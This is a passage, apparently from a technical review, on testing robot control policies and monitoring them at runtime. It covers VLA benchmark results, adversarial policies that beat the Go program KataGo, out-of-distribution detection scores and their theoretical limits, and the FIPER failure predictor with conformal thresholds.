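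Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful rollouts from varied scenes. Its success rate on their full benchmark of 10,030 variants rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera view changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose changed. The same automated process produced the extra rollouts and the tests, so part of the gain comes from training on the kinds of changes tested.

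Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds on 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks overall and on 96.2% of those with a changed starting pose, where π0 scored 6.6%. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult for it. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model trained only on standard LIBERO tasks scores 96.75% on those tasks but 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, which includes changes it did not see in training.

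The RoboSeed evaluation ran each LIBERO-Plus variant once, which gives a precise average over 10,030 variants but almost no information about any single one. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes LIBERO-PRO's official protocol as using 20 rollouts on each of ten tasks per score. If all 200 rollouts succeeded, the average failure rate would be below 1.5% at 95% confidence, but the upper bound for each task would be 14%.

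### Training for a boundary that others can use

A developer can train a policy so that its boundary is easy to describe, rather than mapping the boundary after training. Fang and colleagues, whose definition of the handoff boundary underlies the competence envelope, tried this on 50 simulated tasks with ten rollouts each. Their baseline, π0.5 trained on demonstrations from clean scenes, succeeded in 85.8% of rollouts in clean scenes and 40.0% in randomised ones.

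Their own policy, which also started from π0.5, learned only the parts of each task where the gripper touches an object. Grasp demonstrations began 8 to 12 cm above the point where the gripper should close. A general-purpose AI model, the agent, handled the rest of the task. It moved the gripper into that region, called the policy, checked the result, and tried again if the attempt failed. This system succeeded in 98.4% of rollouts in randomised scenes.

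The 98.4% figure includes an agent that plans, checks and retries, so the gap between it and the 40.0% figure can't be attributed to the policy alone. On short subtasks without the agent, the new policy succeeded in 89.8% of trials in randomised scenes when it started from training poses, and in 83.7% when it started from new poses. On 30 of the tasks, success with the agent ranged from 67.7% to 98.7% depending on which AI model served as the agent, at the same effort setting.

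Harness VLA, an existing system that also combines an agent with a learned policy, succeeded in 72.0% of rollouts in the same randomised scenes. Giving its agent the handoff rule, without changing the policy, raised this to 86.0%. Replacing only the policy raised it to 93.0%, and doing both raised it to 98.4%. Knowing where a policy works can therefore help even if the policy stays the same. Without this information, when Harness VLA's agent corrected the arm and called the policy again, the gripper was on average 80 mm from the training trajectories, and only 36.8% of those rollouts succeeded.

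Chen and colleagues used failures as training data. They ran their policy in 128 copies of a simulated workspace and recorded the stage of the task at which each rollout failed. Training then reinforced the stages the policy had completed and discouraged its behaviour at the stage where it failed. On the real arm, the retrained policy, π0.5, succeeded in 84.4% of 90 rollouts in familiar conditions and 72.2% of 90 in unfamiliar ones. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that used only whether each rollout succeeded or failed, had three and four fewer successes respectively, differences small enough to be chance.

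### Average and worst-case competence

All the success rates so far are averages over conditions that a tester or a program chose. A policy with an excellent average can still lose every time to someone who looks for its weaknesses. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where the program KataGo plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not see its parameters. It learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a version searching deeply enough to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

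The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger in time. Human experts have learned this tactic and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Every move is legal, so these positions lie inside any reasonable operational design domain for a Go program, but they are so rare in KataGo's games against itself that training did not correct the weakness.

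KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network from May 2023 then beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without searching ahead. But after researchers trained the adversary further against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games against a version that did search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

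| Defence | Result against earlier adversaries | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | No losses to the original | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Beat all the earlier ones | Lost 42% of games |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original | Lost 78% of games |

The losses in the last column occurred when KataGo or its replacement searched 65,536 positions per move. New attacks beat all three defences, although the defences did make attacks harder. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so later ones may be stronger.

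A test made up of known failures therefore goes out of date as soon as the developer trains against it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took much less computing power than finding it; in the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. A developer who wants evidence about the worst case has to run a new search after each round of training. If the search finds no failures, the developer learns only that this search, with this computing budget, found none.

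Whether the worst case matters depends on the use. The KataGo adversary ignores how likely a position is, whereas adaptive stress testing gives extra reward for likely disturbances. For a shuttle on a hospital loop, likely failures probably matter more, because few people will spend months trying to make it fail. But a bad case can recur without an opponent, as with the conveyor belt that always delivers blocks to a bad position.

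### Proof instead of sampling

For some small systems, formal verification can replace sampling. The developer specifies a region of inputs and a property the output must have, and a program tries to prove that the property holds at every point in the region. One method is to calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. For example, if x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x − y + 3 must lie between 2 and 5, so it can never be negative. If the calculated range is too wide to show whether the property holds, the program divides the region and tries again. A successful proof covers every input in the region, including the worst case, so it needs no confidence level.

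A developer can write a safety rule for the collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS in terms of its five inputs, such as "never advise a climb when another aircraft is just above." For a policy that works from camera images, nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, though a program may be able to prove that small changes to the pixels of one image barely change the output. Proving that a whole rollout is safe also takes a mathematical model of how the world responds to each action, and the proof is reliable only if that model is accurate. For such policies, it is more practical to verify a simple component around the network, such as a limiter that keeps the shuttle below 15 km/h in rain whatever the policy outputs, although the developer still has to test whether the rain sensor works.

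## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Tests before release can't cover every situation a policy will encounter, so developers also build monitors that check inputs as they arrive. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An OOD detector scores how unlike the training data an input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. It doesn't need a list of operating conditions, so it could in principle react to a horse on the hospital loop even if nobody had anticipated one.

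Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors were developed for image classifiers, usually to flag pictures that belong to none of the classes in the training data. For example, a detector for a classifier trained on cats and dogs should flag a picture of an aeroplane.

### Four scores

A classifier turns an image x into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits f_1, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

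p(c | x) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016. If the score is low, the prediction is uncertain, and the detector treats the image as unfamiliar.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) therefore give the same maximum probability, 0.665. The energy score also reflects their overall size:

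E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k).

The two images have energies of −2.41 and −12.41. Lower energy counts as more familiar, so the first image is more suspicious. Familiar images often do have lower energy, but the usual training loss doesn't require this because it depends only on differences between logits.

Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead, meaning the numbers φ(x) in the layer just before the logits. The developer calculates the mean μ_c of the features for each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those means. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

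M(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The covariance matrix gives more weight to departures along features that normally vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an image 2 units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 1, while one 2 units away along the second scores 16.

The fourth score is −log p(x), where p(x) is a generative model's estimate of the training data's probability density. The detector flags inputs with low density. When the input has only a few variables, a kernel density estimate is enough. It places a small bump on each training example and adds the bumps. For images, developers use neural networks such as diffusion models.

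### Setting a threshold with familiar data

A developer can set the threshold without any OOD examples. The developer runs the detector on familiar inputs kept out of training and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. With 1,000 held-out images, 50 score above the threshold, so about 5% of later familiar images should set off a false alarm. (Conformal prediction refines this procedure to give a guarantee.) The calculation doesn't show how many OOD inputs the detector will miss.

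A false alarm rate of 5% per image is far too high for most policies, because at 30 images a second the detector would raise 90 false alarms a minute. The developer can instead take the highest score from each of 200 normal rollouts and use the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. About one normal rollout in 20 then sets off an alarm, but the higher threshold also makes the detector miss more inputs that are unlike the training data.

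Some detectors have constants that developers tune on OOD examples, and others learn from such examples how to combine several measurements. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested how much of the resulting improvement carries over to new kinds of OOD input. They compared the usual protocol, which fits a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tests it on the other half, with fitting it on several OOD datasets and testing it on a different one. Their familiar data were ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. They reported average AUROCs.

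| Detector | ImageNet, usual protocol | ImageNet, new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, usual protocol | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No OOD data | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, tuned on a standard validation dataset | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Linear fit to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The linear fit looks excellent under the usual protocol, but on CIFAR-100 it detects new kinds of OOD input less well than the detector that used no OOD data at all. It had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Lee and Kang derive a formula for the lost separation:

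‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

Here Δ is the displacement of the new OOD dataset from the familiar data in feature space, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. In practice, OOD datasets may lie in different directions, with one near the cats and another near the trucks. If they all lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and nothing would be lost.

The loss was much smaller when the detector couldn't use this information. In one comparison, two 13-parameter detectors received the distances from an image to every class, but one received them sorted by size, which hid the class each distance belonged to. On ImageNet, sorting cut the loss from 11.5 percentage points of AUROC to 2.3.

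Tuning a single constant did no harm, but it barely improved on the detector without constants. A developer who fits anything more complicated should test it on a kind of OOD data not used in the fitting.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better tuning cannot fix these methods. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those in training, and softmax probability measures how unsure the classifier is about which familiar label to assign. The developer wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution, which neither method measures.

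In one experiment, a classifier trained on small pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes. But the features it computed for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs. Similarly, a policy trained to grasp plain wooden blocks may never learn to detect whether an object is glossy.

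This classifier was small and had only three classes, so Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features, an advantage no real detector has. The oracle still could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes. Even for the largest network in a later comparison, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect separation. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible because no detector can separate inputs whose features are the same.

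A non-linear detector, or one that uses earlier layers of the network, might do better, so "irreducible" is a little too strong. But non-linearity may not help much. When Lee and Kang replaced their linear fit with a small neural network, AUROC on ImageNet under the usual protocol rose only from 0.989 to 0.991. An oracle's score can also overstate what a real detector could achieve, because the oracle may fit quirks of one dataset, such as a style of photography, that a real detector couldn't rely on.

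For many OOD datasets, a network's features contain the information needed for detection, but it is hard to know which features to use. Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance using only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from one OOD dataset, and AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one network, the combinations that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on close-up textures and wildlife photographs, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs to expect can't choose the right combinations in advance.

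Scores based on logits fail in two further ways. Some familiar images are ambiguous, such as photographs that contain objects from several classes. The classifier rightly assigns them low confidence, which causes the detector to flag them as unfamiliar. When the familiar images were all of this kind, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only around 0.6. Classifiers can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. Close-ups of striped surfaces received about the same confidence as familiar images, so every logit-based score did little better than chance at detecting them.

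A popular remedy is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that such models disagree less as familiar training data grows, but out-of-distribution inputs don't become rarer. Another remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about a sample of outliers. In their test, this helped with most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A robot arm's developer may not want that tradeoff, because it is usually better for the arm to keep working under a new lamp than to stop and report it.

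A third option is to add a class for "anything else", which works if the developer can collect examples that resemble what will turn up later. One classifier was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### The trouble with density

Density under a generative model seems closer to what the developer wants, but it is still only part of the answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to

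p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar),

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the best model of the training data isn't the best detector of OOD inputs. Familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, including −2, although −2 is less likely under the OOD distribution than under the familiar one. This detector has an AUROC of about 0.855, whereas treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.921.

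The example is weaker evidence against using density than it looks, because the better detector depends on OOD inputs being larger. If the OOD mean were −2, that detector's AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the perfect model would still score 0.855. Density is the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which way inputs will shift.

A more practical problem is that density depends on details the developer may not care about. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to ten. A model that learns the frequency of each breed makes a typical dog 100 times less probable than a typical cat, so dogs look unfamiliar. A model that fits the data better can also be worse at detection. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a model's fit to ImageNet features, it got better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD. Similarly, a diffusion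 model trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on, so its reconstruction error was a poor sign of unfamiliarity.

### Limits on every detector

These objections concern particular scores, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved limits for any method that learns only from familiar data. They consider a collection of problems, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and another of OOD inputs. An algorithm receives samples of the familiar inputs and chooses a detector from a fixed set. OOD detection is learnable if, as the sample grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that the set allows, at a rate that holds for every problem in the collection.

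If the collection includes every possible problem, OOD detection is learnable only if all the detectors in the set separate familiar inputs from OOD ones in the same way. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either distribution. The oily blocks that look just like dry ones on camera are an example, since training data from dry blocks can't show how many oily ones the arm will encounter.

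Ruling out overlap isn't enough. OOD detection is still not learnable under three further assumptions:

1. For every input, at least one detector in the set flags it.
2. The set has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can divide into two groups in every possible way.
3. There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept as familiar.

Neural networks of a fixed size normally satisfy the second assumption. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning is possible, so OOD detection is harder in this sense. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC.

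"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" shows that when familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) data don't overlap, a large enough standard fully connected network can make OOD detection learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite, but no such network can if it is infinite. Digital images meet the finite condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But with one familiar class, the network must be able to represent almost every possible way of dividing the inputs into familiar and OOD, which is far beyond any real network for camera images.

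The theorems use a stricter standard than most developers need, because they require one algorithm to work for every problem in a huge collection, including problems with the most difficult OOD inputs possible. Fang and colleagues also prove that OOD detection is learnable in some narrower collections, for example where OOD inputs are clearly far from familiar ones and the space of inputs is bounded. They conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different settings instead of expecting a universal one.

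Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough to reach a given accuracy on any problem. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still eventually stops and reaches that accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the problem and has no fixed limit. All the results below assume no overlap.

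| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| OOD inputs are at least a known distance from familiar ones | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie within a region of known maximum size |
| The density of familiar or OOD inputs changes no faster than a known rate | Possible | Possible if familiar inputs lie within a region of known maximum size |
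| Every point between two familiar inputs is also familiar | Impossible with two or more variables | Impossible with two or more variables |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Possible | Impossible with two or more variables |

OOD inputs are easier to detect when they are far from familiar ones. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, familiar inputs fill this range except for one gap, and every OOD input falls in the middle of the gap. However many training examples there are, the gap may still be narrower than the spaces between them. A detector that accepts inputs in those spaces may miss every OOD input, while one that flags them raises a false alarm on almost every new familiar input.

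Now suppose the developer knows that OOD inputs are always more than 0.05 from any familiar input. The detector can then accept everything within 0.05 of a training example without missing any OOD inputs. The range divides into 20 cells of that width, and one training example in a cell is enough for the detector to accept every input in that cell. With 736 examples, the expected false alarm rate is below 1% however the familiar inputs are distributed.

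With ten variables instead of one, there would be more than ten trillion cells of that width. Real data usually fill only a small part of the space, so a detector may need far fewer examples than that. The developer must also know the minimum distance beforehand, and any value is hard to justify without having seen OOD inputs. The assumption about points in between is even harder to defend for photographs, since a blend of a cat and a truck isn't a familiar image.

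These results make the success of practical detectors less surprising. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have helpful properties of this kind, and that practical methods may face average cases rather than worst cases.

### How well current detectors work

An AUROC of 0.891 on ImageNet without any OOD data is useful, even if the score measures something slightly different from what the developer wants. Larger models also help. In tests by Li and colleagues on ImageNet-OOD, a detector that used the largest logit, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, missed 84.6% of OOD images with a small network, ResNet-18, and 44.8% with a very large one, ViT-G/14 DINOv2. Random guessing would miss 95%. Researchers call the miss rate at this threshold FPR@95 because they count familiar images as positives, which makes a missed OOD image a false positive.

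Results also depend heavily on the test images. Many benchmarks take their OOD images from a different source than ImageNet, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in photographic style. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but was labelled as an electric ray.

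They tested 21 detectors with each of eight classifiers. The best combination missed 64.4% of the OOD images at the same 95% threshold. For the weakest classifier, even the best detector missed 80.2%. Variants of Mahalanobis distance performed best for six of the eight classifiers, though often by only a few percentage points. Models that match images to text missed at least 51% in every configuration.

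Results from the same benchmark also partly support the detectors' defenders. With EVA02-L, a strong classifier, the miss rate was 3.8 times as high on the new images as on NINCO, an earlier benchmark whose creators had checked every image. This implies a miss rate of only about 17% to 21% on NINCO. The new images are unusually hard because they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, and over half show close relatives of a familiar class. A developer who mainly expects inputs that are obviously unlike the training data can hope for a miss rate closer to NINCO's.

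People also struggle with the hard cases. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 images that an earlier project had not assigned to any class. Their annotators had reverse image search, descriptions from an AI model and lists of similar classes. They placed 655 images outside the 1,000 classes and 962 inside, and could not settle the other 980. Whether images like these are "unlike the training data" has no clear answer, even with a better score.

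### Familiar frames in an unfamiliar sequence

Classifier scores need adaptation before they suit a policy. A policy's uncertainty about its next action is a poor sign of an unfamiliar input, because a familiar input may allow several equally good actions, such as grasping a cup by the handle or the rim. Mahalanobis distance and density avoid this problem because the developer can apply them to observations without class labels.

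Features can mislead in a different way if the policy started from a broadly trained model. A mug may look familiar in a VLA model's features because the model was trained on photographs of mugs, even if its robot data contained none.

A detector that checks one observation at a time can miss a problem that appears only in how observations follow one another. Suppose a gripper normally moves 3 cm when the policy tells it to move 3 cm, but a worn motor now moves it only 2 cm. The gripper still passes through positions it has visited many times, so the detector flags nothing, even though the step from one observation to the next is unfamiliar.

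In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured this with a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The policy receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and chooses which engine to fire, if any. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal rollouts, then tested them on 20 rollouts for each of nine disturbances. Each disturbance began a third of the way through the rollout, with 334 steps left.

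Some detectors used only the current state. Another calculated statistics over a sliding window of recent steps, such as averages and trends. A third type, the dynamics model, predicted the next state from the current state and action. Its score was the smallest squared error among a set of sampled predictions:

z_t = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}‖².

For the worn motor, a model that predicts a 3 cm movement would be off by 1 cm and have a score of 1, even though the new position is familiar. Here are the detectors with the highest AUROC for six of the disturbances.

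| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | Average steps until its alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every reading | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements too large | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Readings arrive late | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334.0 |

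The detectors were nearly perfect when the readings looked wrong. When the readings were late, every state still came from normal flight, up to ten steps earlier, so the density detector had no abnormal states to flag. Even the dynamics model, which uses the relation between states and actions, was only moderately better than chance.

The last column shows that a detector can also raise its alarm late or never. Mittag and colleagues recorded a delay of 334 steps when no alarm came before the end of a run, so the dynamics model's delay of 334 for the main engine fault means it never raised one. They had set its threshold at the highest score from held-out normal data, which kept false alarms rare but also delayed true ones. When all movements were too large, window statistics had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly lower than the dynamics model's, but raised an alarm after 27 steps on average, compared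 with 297 for the dynamics model. For a spacecraft close to the ground, the earlier alarm would probably matter more than the higher AUROC, as long as the false alarm rate was tolerable.

Time can also distort the AUROC. Even in a normal flight, scores may rise as the spacecraft nears landing, so a detector can appear to work if testers compare late, disturbed steps with early, normal ones. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each disturbed step with the same step of a normal rollout. One detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, so its scores had mostly reflected how late in the flight each step came.

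The experiment covers one policy in one simple simulator, and the researchers delayed the readings only in recordings of flights the policy had made with correct ones. On a real spacecraft, the policy would act on the late readings and might steer into strange positions. That would make the fault easier to detect, but perhaps only once the landing was going wrong.

For a robot arm with a camera, predicting the next observation is much harder than predicting eight numbers. Simple window statistics may still catch some failures. When the arm hovers over a table leg, for instance, the time since the gripper last made progress soon exceeds anything in the training data. But the developer has to think of measuring that time, and may need another statistic to catch a different failure. An alarm would still mean only that the sequence is unusual, since an arm that pauses longer than any demonstrator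 may still finish the task.

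## Predicting failure while the policy runs

A failure predictor is a program that estimates during a rollout whether the policy will fail. It often uses the same kinds of scores as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, but developers judge it by whether its alarms coincide with failures, since a policy can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should evaluate monitors by how well they catch a model's mistakes. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one, the model scope is

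D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A classifier's scope is its version of a competence envelope. Two classifiers trained on the same images can have different scopes, but a perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag the same inputs for both.

To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. They combined 27 OOD test sets with two types of network to make 54 scenarios. A third of these used images of new classes, a third used brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third used adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. With new classes, the perfect detector's median recall (the share of the model's errors that it flagged) was below 0.93, because it missed the familiar images that the model got wrong.

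Recall was lower still for altered and attacked images, and the detector also rejected many images that the model classified correctly. For example, doubling the brightness lowered one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every mistake.

The 0.93 figure also depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images and is tested on 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 images of new classes. It gets 630 of the familiar images and all 10,000 of the new ones wrong, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of its errors. If only 100 images in 10,000 are of new classes, the classifier gets about 624 familiar images and 100 new ones wrong, and the same detector catches 14% of the errors.

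These experiments used image classifiers, but robot policies show a similar mismatch. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran the VLA model OpenVLA in 1,400 simulated rollouts with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. The policy still succeeded in 751 of them. A monitor that stopped the arm at every such change would have prevented more successes than failures.

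### FIPER's two scores

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a failure predictor that tries to separate harmful changes from harmless ones by monitoring the policy's actions as well as its observations. It is designed for policies that randomly sample a chunk of several future actions at once, so the same image can lead to different chunks.

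The observation score uses random network distillation, which works like this:

1. The developer creates a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never trains it.
2. The developer trains another network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on observations from successful rollouts.
3. In a new rollout, the score is the distance between the two outputs, ‖f(o) − g(o)‖, where f is the predictor and g is the target.

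The predictor has learned to match the target's arbitrary outputs only on observations like those in its training data, so a large distance between the two networks' outputs suggests an unfamiliar observation. Both networks receive the policy's internal features instead of raw pixels, which makes the score less sensitive to changes that the policy ignores.

For the action score, FIPER samples a batch of chunks from the policy for the same observation, between 30 and 256 in the experiments. It sorts the predicted gripper positions for each future step into bins and calculates the entropy,

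E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples in bin c. The score is the sum over all the steps in the chunk.

Entropy suits tasks that have several good solutions. If half the samples go to a cup's handle and half to its rim, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the handle and rim are. If the samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, the entropy is 3 bits. Variance could be higher in the first case, even though the samples there show two clear plans rather than the lack of any clear plan in the second.

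FIPER then adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so that one odd image or brief uncertainty in the policy's actions has little effect. It raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

FIPER sets its thresholds from successful rollouts alone. Conformal prediction is a way to do this so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate δ. In the simplest version, the developer records the highest score in each of M successful rollouts and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

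k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

With 50 rollouts and δ = 0.1, k is 46. If a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores.

Small calibration sets restrict the choice of δ. With ten rollouts, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues used ten calibration rollouts for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged their results over values of δ from 0.01 to 0.10. On those tasks, the guarantee could apply only at δ = 0.10, if at all.

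Requiring both scores to be high preserves the guarantee, because an alarm then requires the action score to cross its threshold, which happens in at most a fraction δ of successful rollouts. But the guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit missed failures in the same way, developers would need a representative sample of failures, which they don't have to collect with FIPER.

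The guarantee also applies only to rollouts under the calibration conditions. FIPER's tests included changed objects and positions, and its two conformal thresholds gave false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful rollouts, against an average target of 5.5%. Some of the excess may also come from using the same rollouts to train the observation score and set its threshold, which probably made the threshold too low.

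Römer and colleagues compared three types of threshold. Alarm times here are fractions of the maximum rollout length, averaged over the failures that FIPER detected.

| Threshold | Limits false alarms | True positive rate | True negative rate | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant value | Yes | 0.59 | 0.87 | 45% |
| Conformal band that varies over time | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 | 47% |
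| Separate quantile at each step | No | 0.91 | 0.65 | 30% |

FIPER's headline accuracy of 0.78 comes from the last row and is a balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The conformal band has the same accuracy, but Römer and colleagues prefer the separate quantiles because those give earlier alarms.

That threshold doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate for a whole rollout, because a successful rollout can cross it at any step. If each step had a 10% chance of a false alarm and the steps were independent, 65% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one within ten steps. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure is lower, but it can still exceed 10%.

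### How strong the evidence for FIPER is

The accuracy of 0.78 is probably a little high, because Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and window lengths that worked best on the test tasks. They gave the competing methods the same advantage. Accuracy varied between tasks, from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair under a table.

The evidence for combining FIPER's two scores is weaker than it appears from the averages. On the three simulated tasks, FIPER was at most one percentage point more accurate than its action score alone. Nearly all the benefit came from the real-robot tasks, where accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for folding a rope and from 0.80 to 0.96 for the chair task. Each of those tasks had only 20 test rollouts.

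FIPER also did better than part of Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and others published in 2024. Many policies plan further ahead than they act. A policy might plan 16 actions, carry out eight and then plan again, so the last eight actions of the old plan overlap with the first eight of the new one. The part of Sentinel that was tested samples many plans at each step and raises an alarm if the overlapping parts keep disagreeing. On FIPER's test tasks, it caught 52% of failures and raised no alarm on 83% of successes. It had trouble with tasks that allow several good solutions, because plans change sharply when the policy commits to one.

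Sentinel's other part is a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress. Römer and colleagues left such models out of the comparison because the models respond only once an error is visible. That is a fair reason in a study of early prediction, but a progress check may be the best way to catch an arm that hovers smoothly and consistently without advancing the task.

### False alarms when failures are rare

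Failures were common in FIPER's tests. In the block-stacking task, for example, the policy failed in 40% of rollouts even under familiar conditions. A robot in regular use should fail far less often, so a larger share of alarms would be false. If half of all rollouts failed, 72% of the alarms from FIPER's best-scoring version would be correct. If 5% of 1,000 rollouts failed, it would catch about 45 of the 50 failures but also interrupt about 332 of the 950 successes, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

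The conformal band's alarms are real somewhat more often, 36 out of 188 (19%), but it misses 14 failures instead of about five. For half of all alarms to be real while still catching 91% of failures, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 35% to just under 5%.

The false alarm rate might be lower than 12% in a workplace where objects rarely change, because FIPER's rate comes partly from tests with deliberately changed objects. A 12% rate may be acceptable if the arm responds to an alarm by pausing for two seconds and taking another picture, but probably not if someone has to walk across a warehouse to check it.

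### Learning from failures with SAFE

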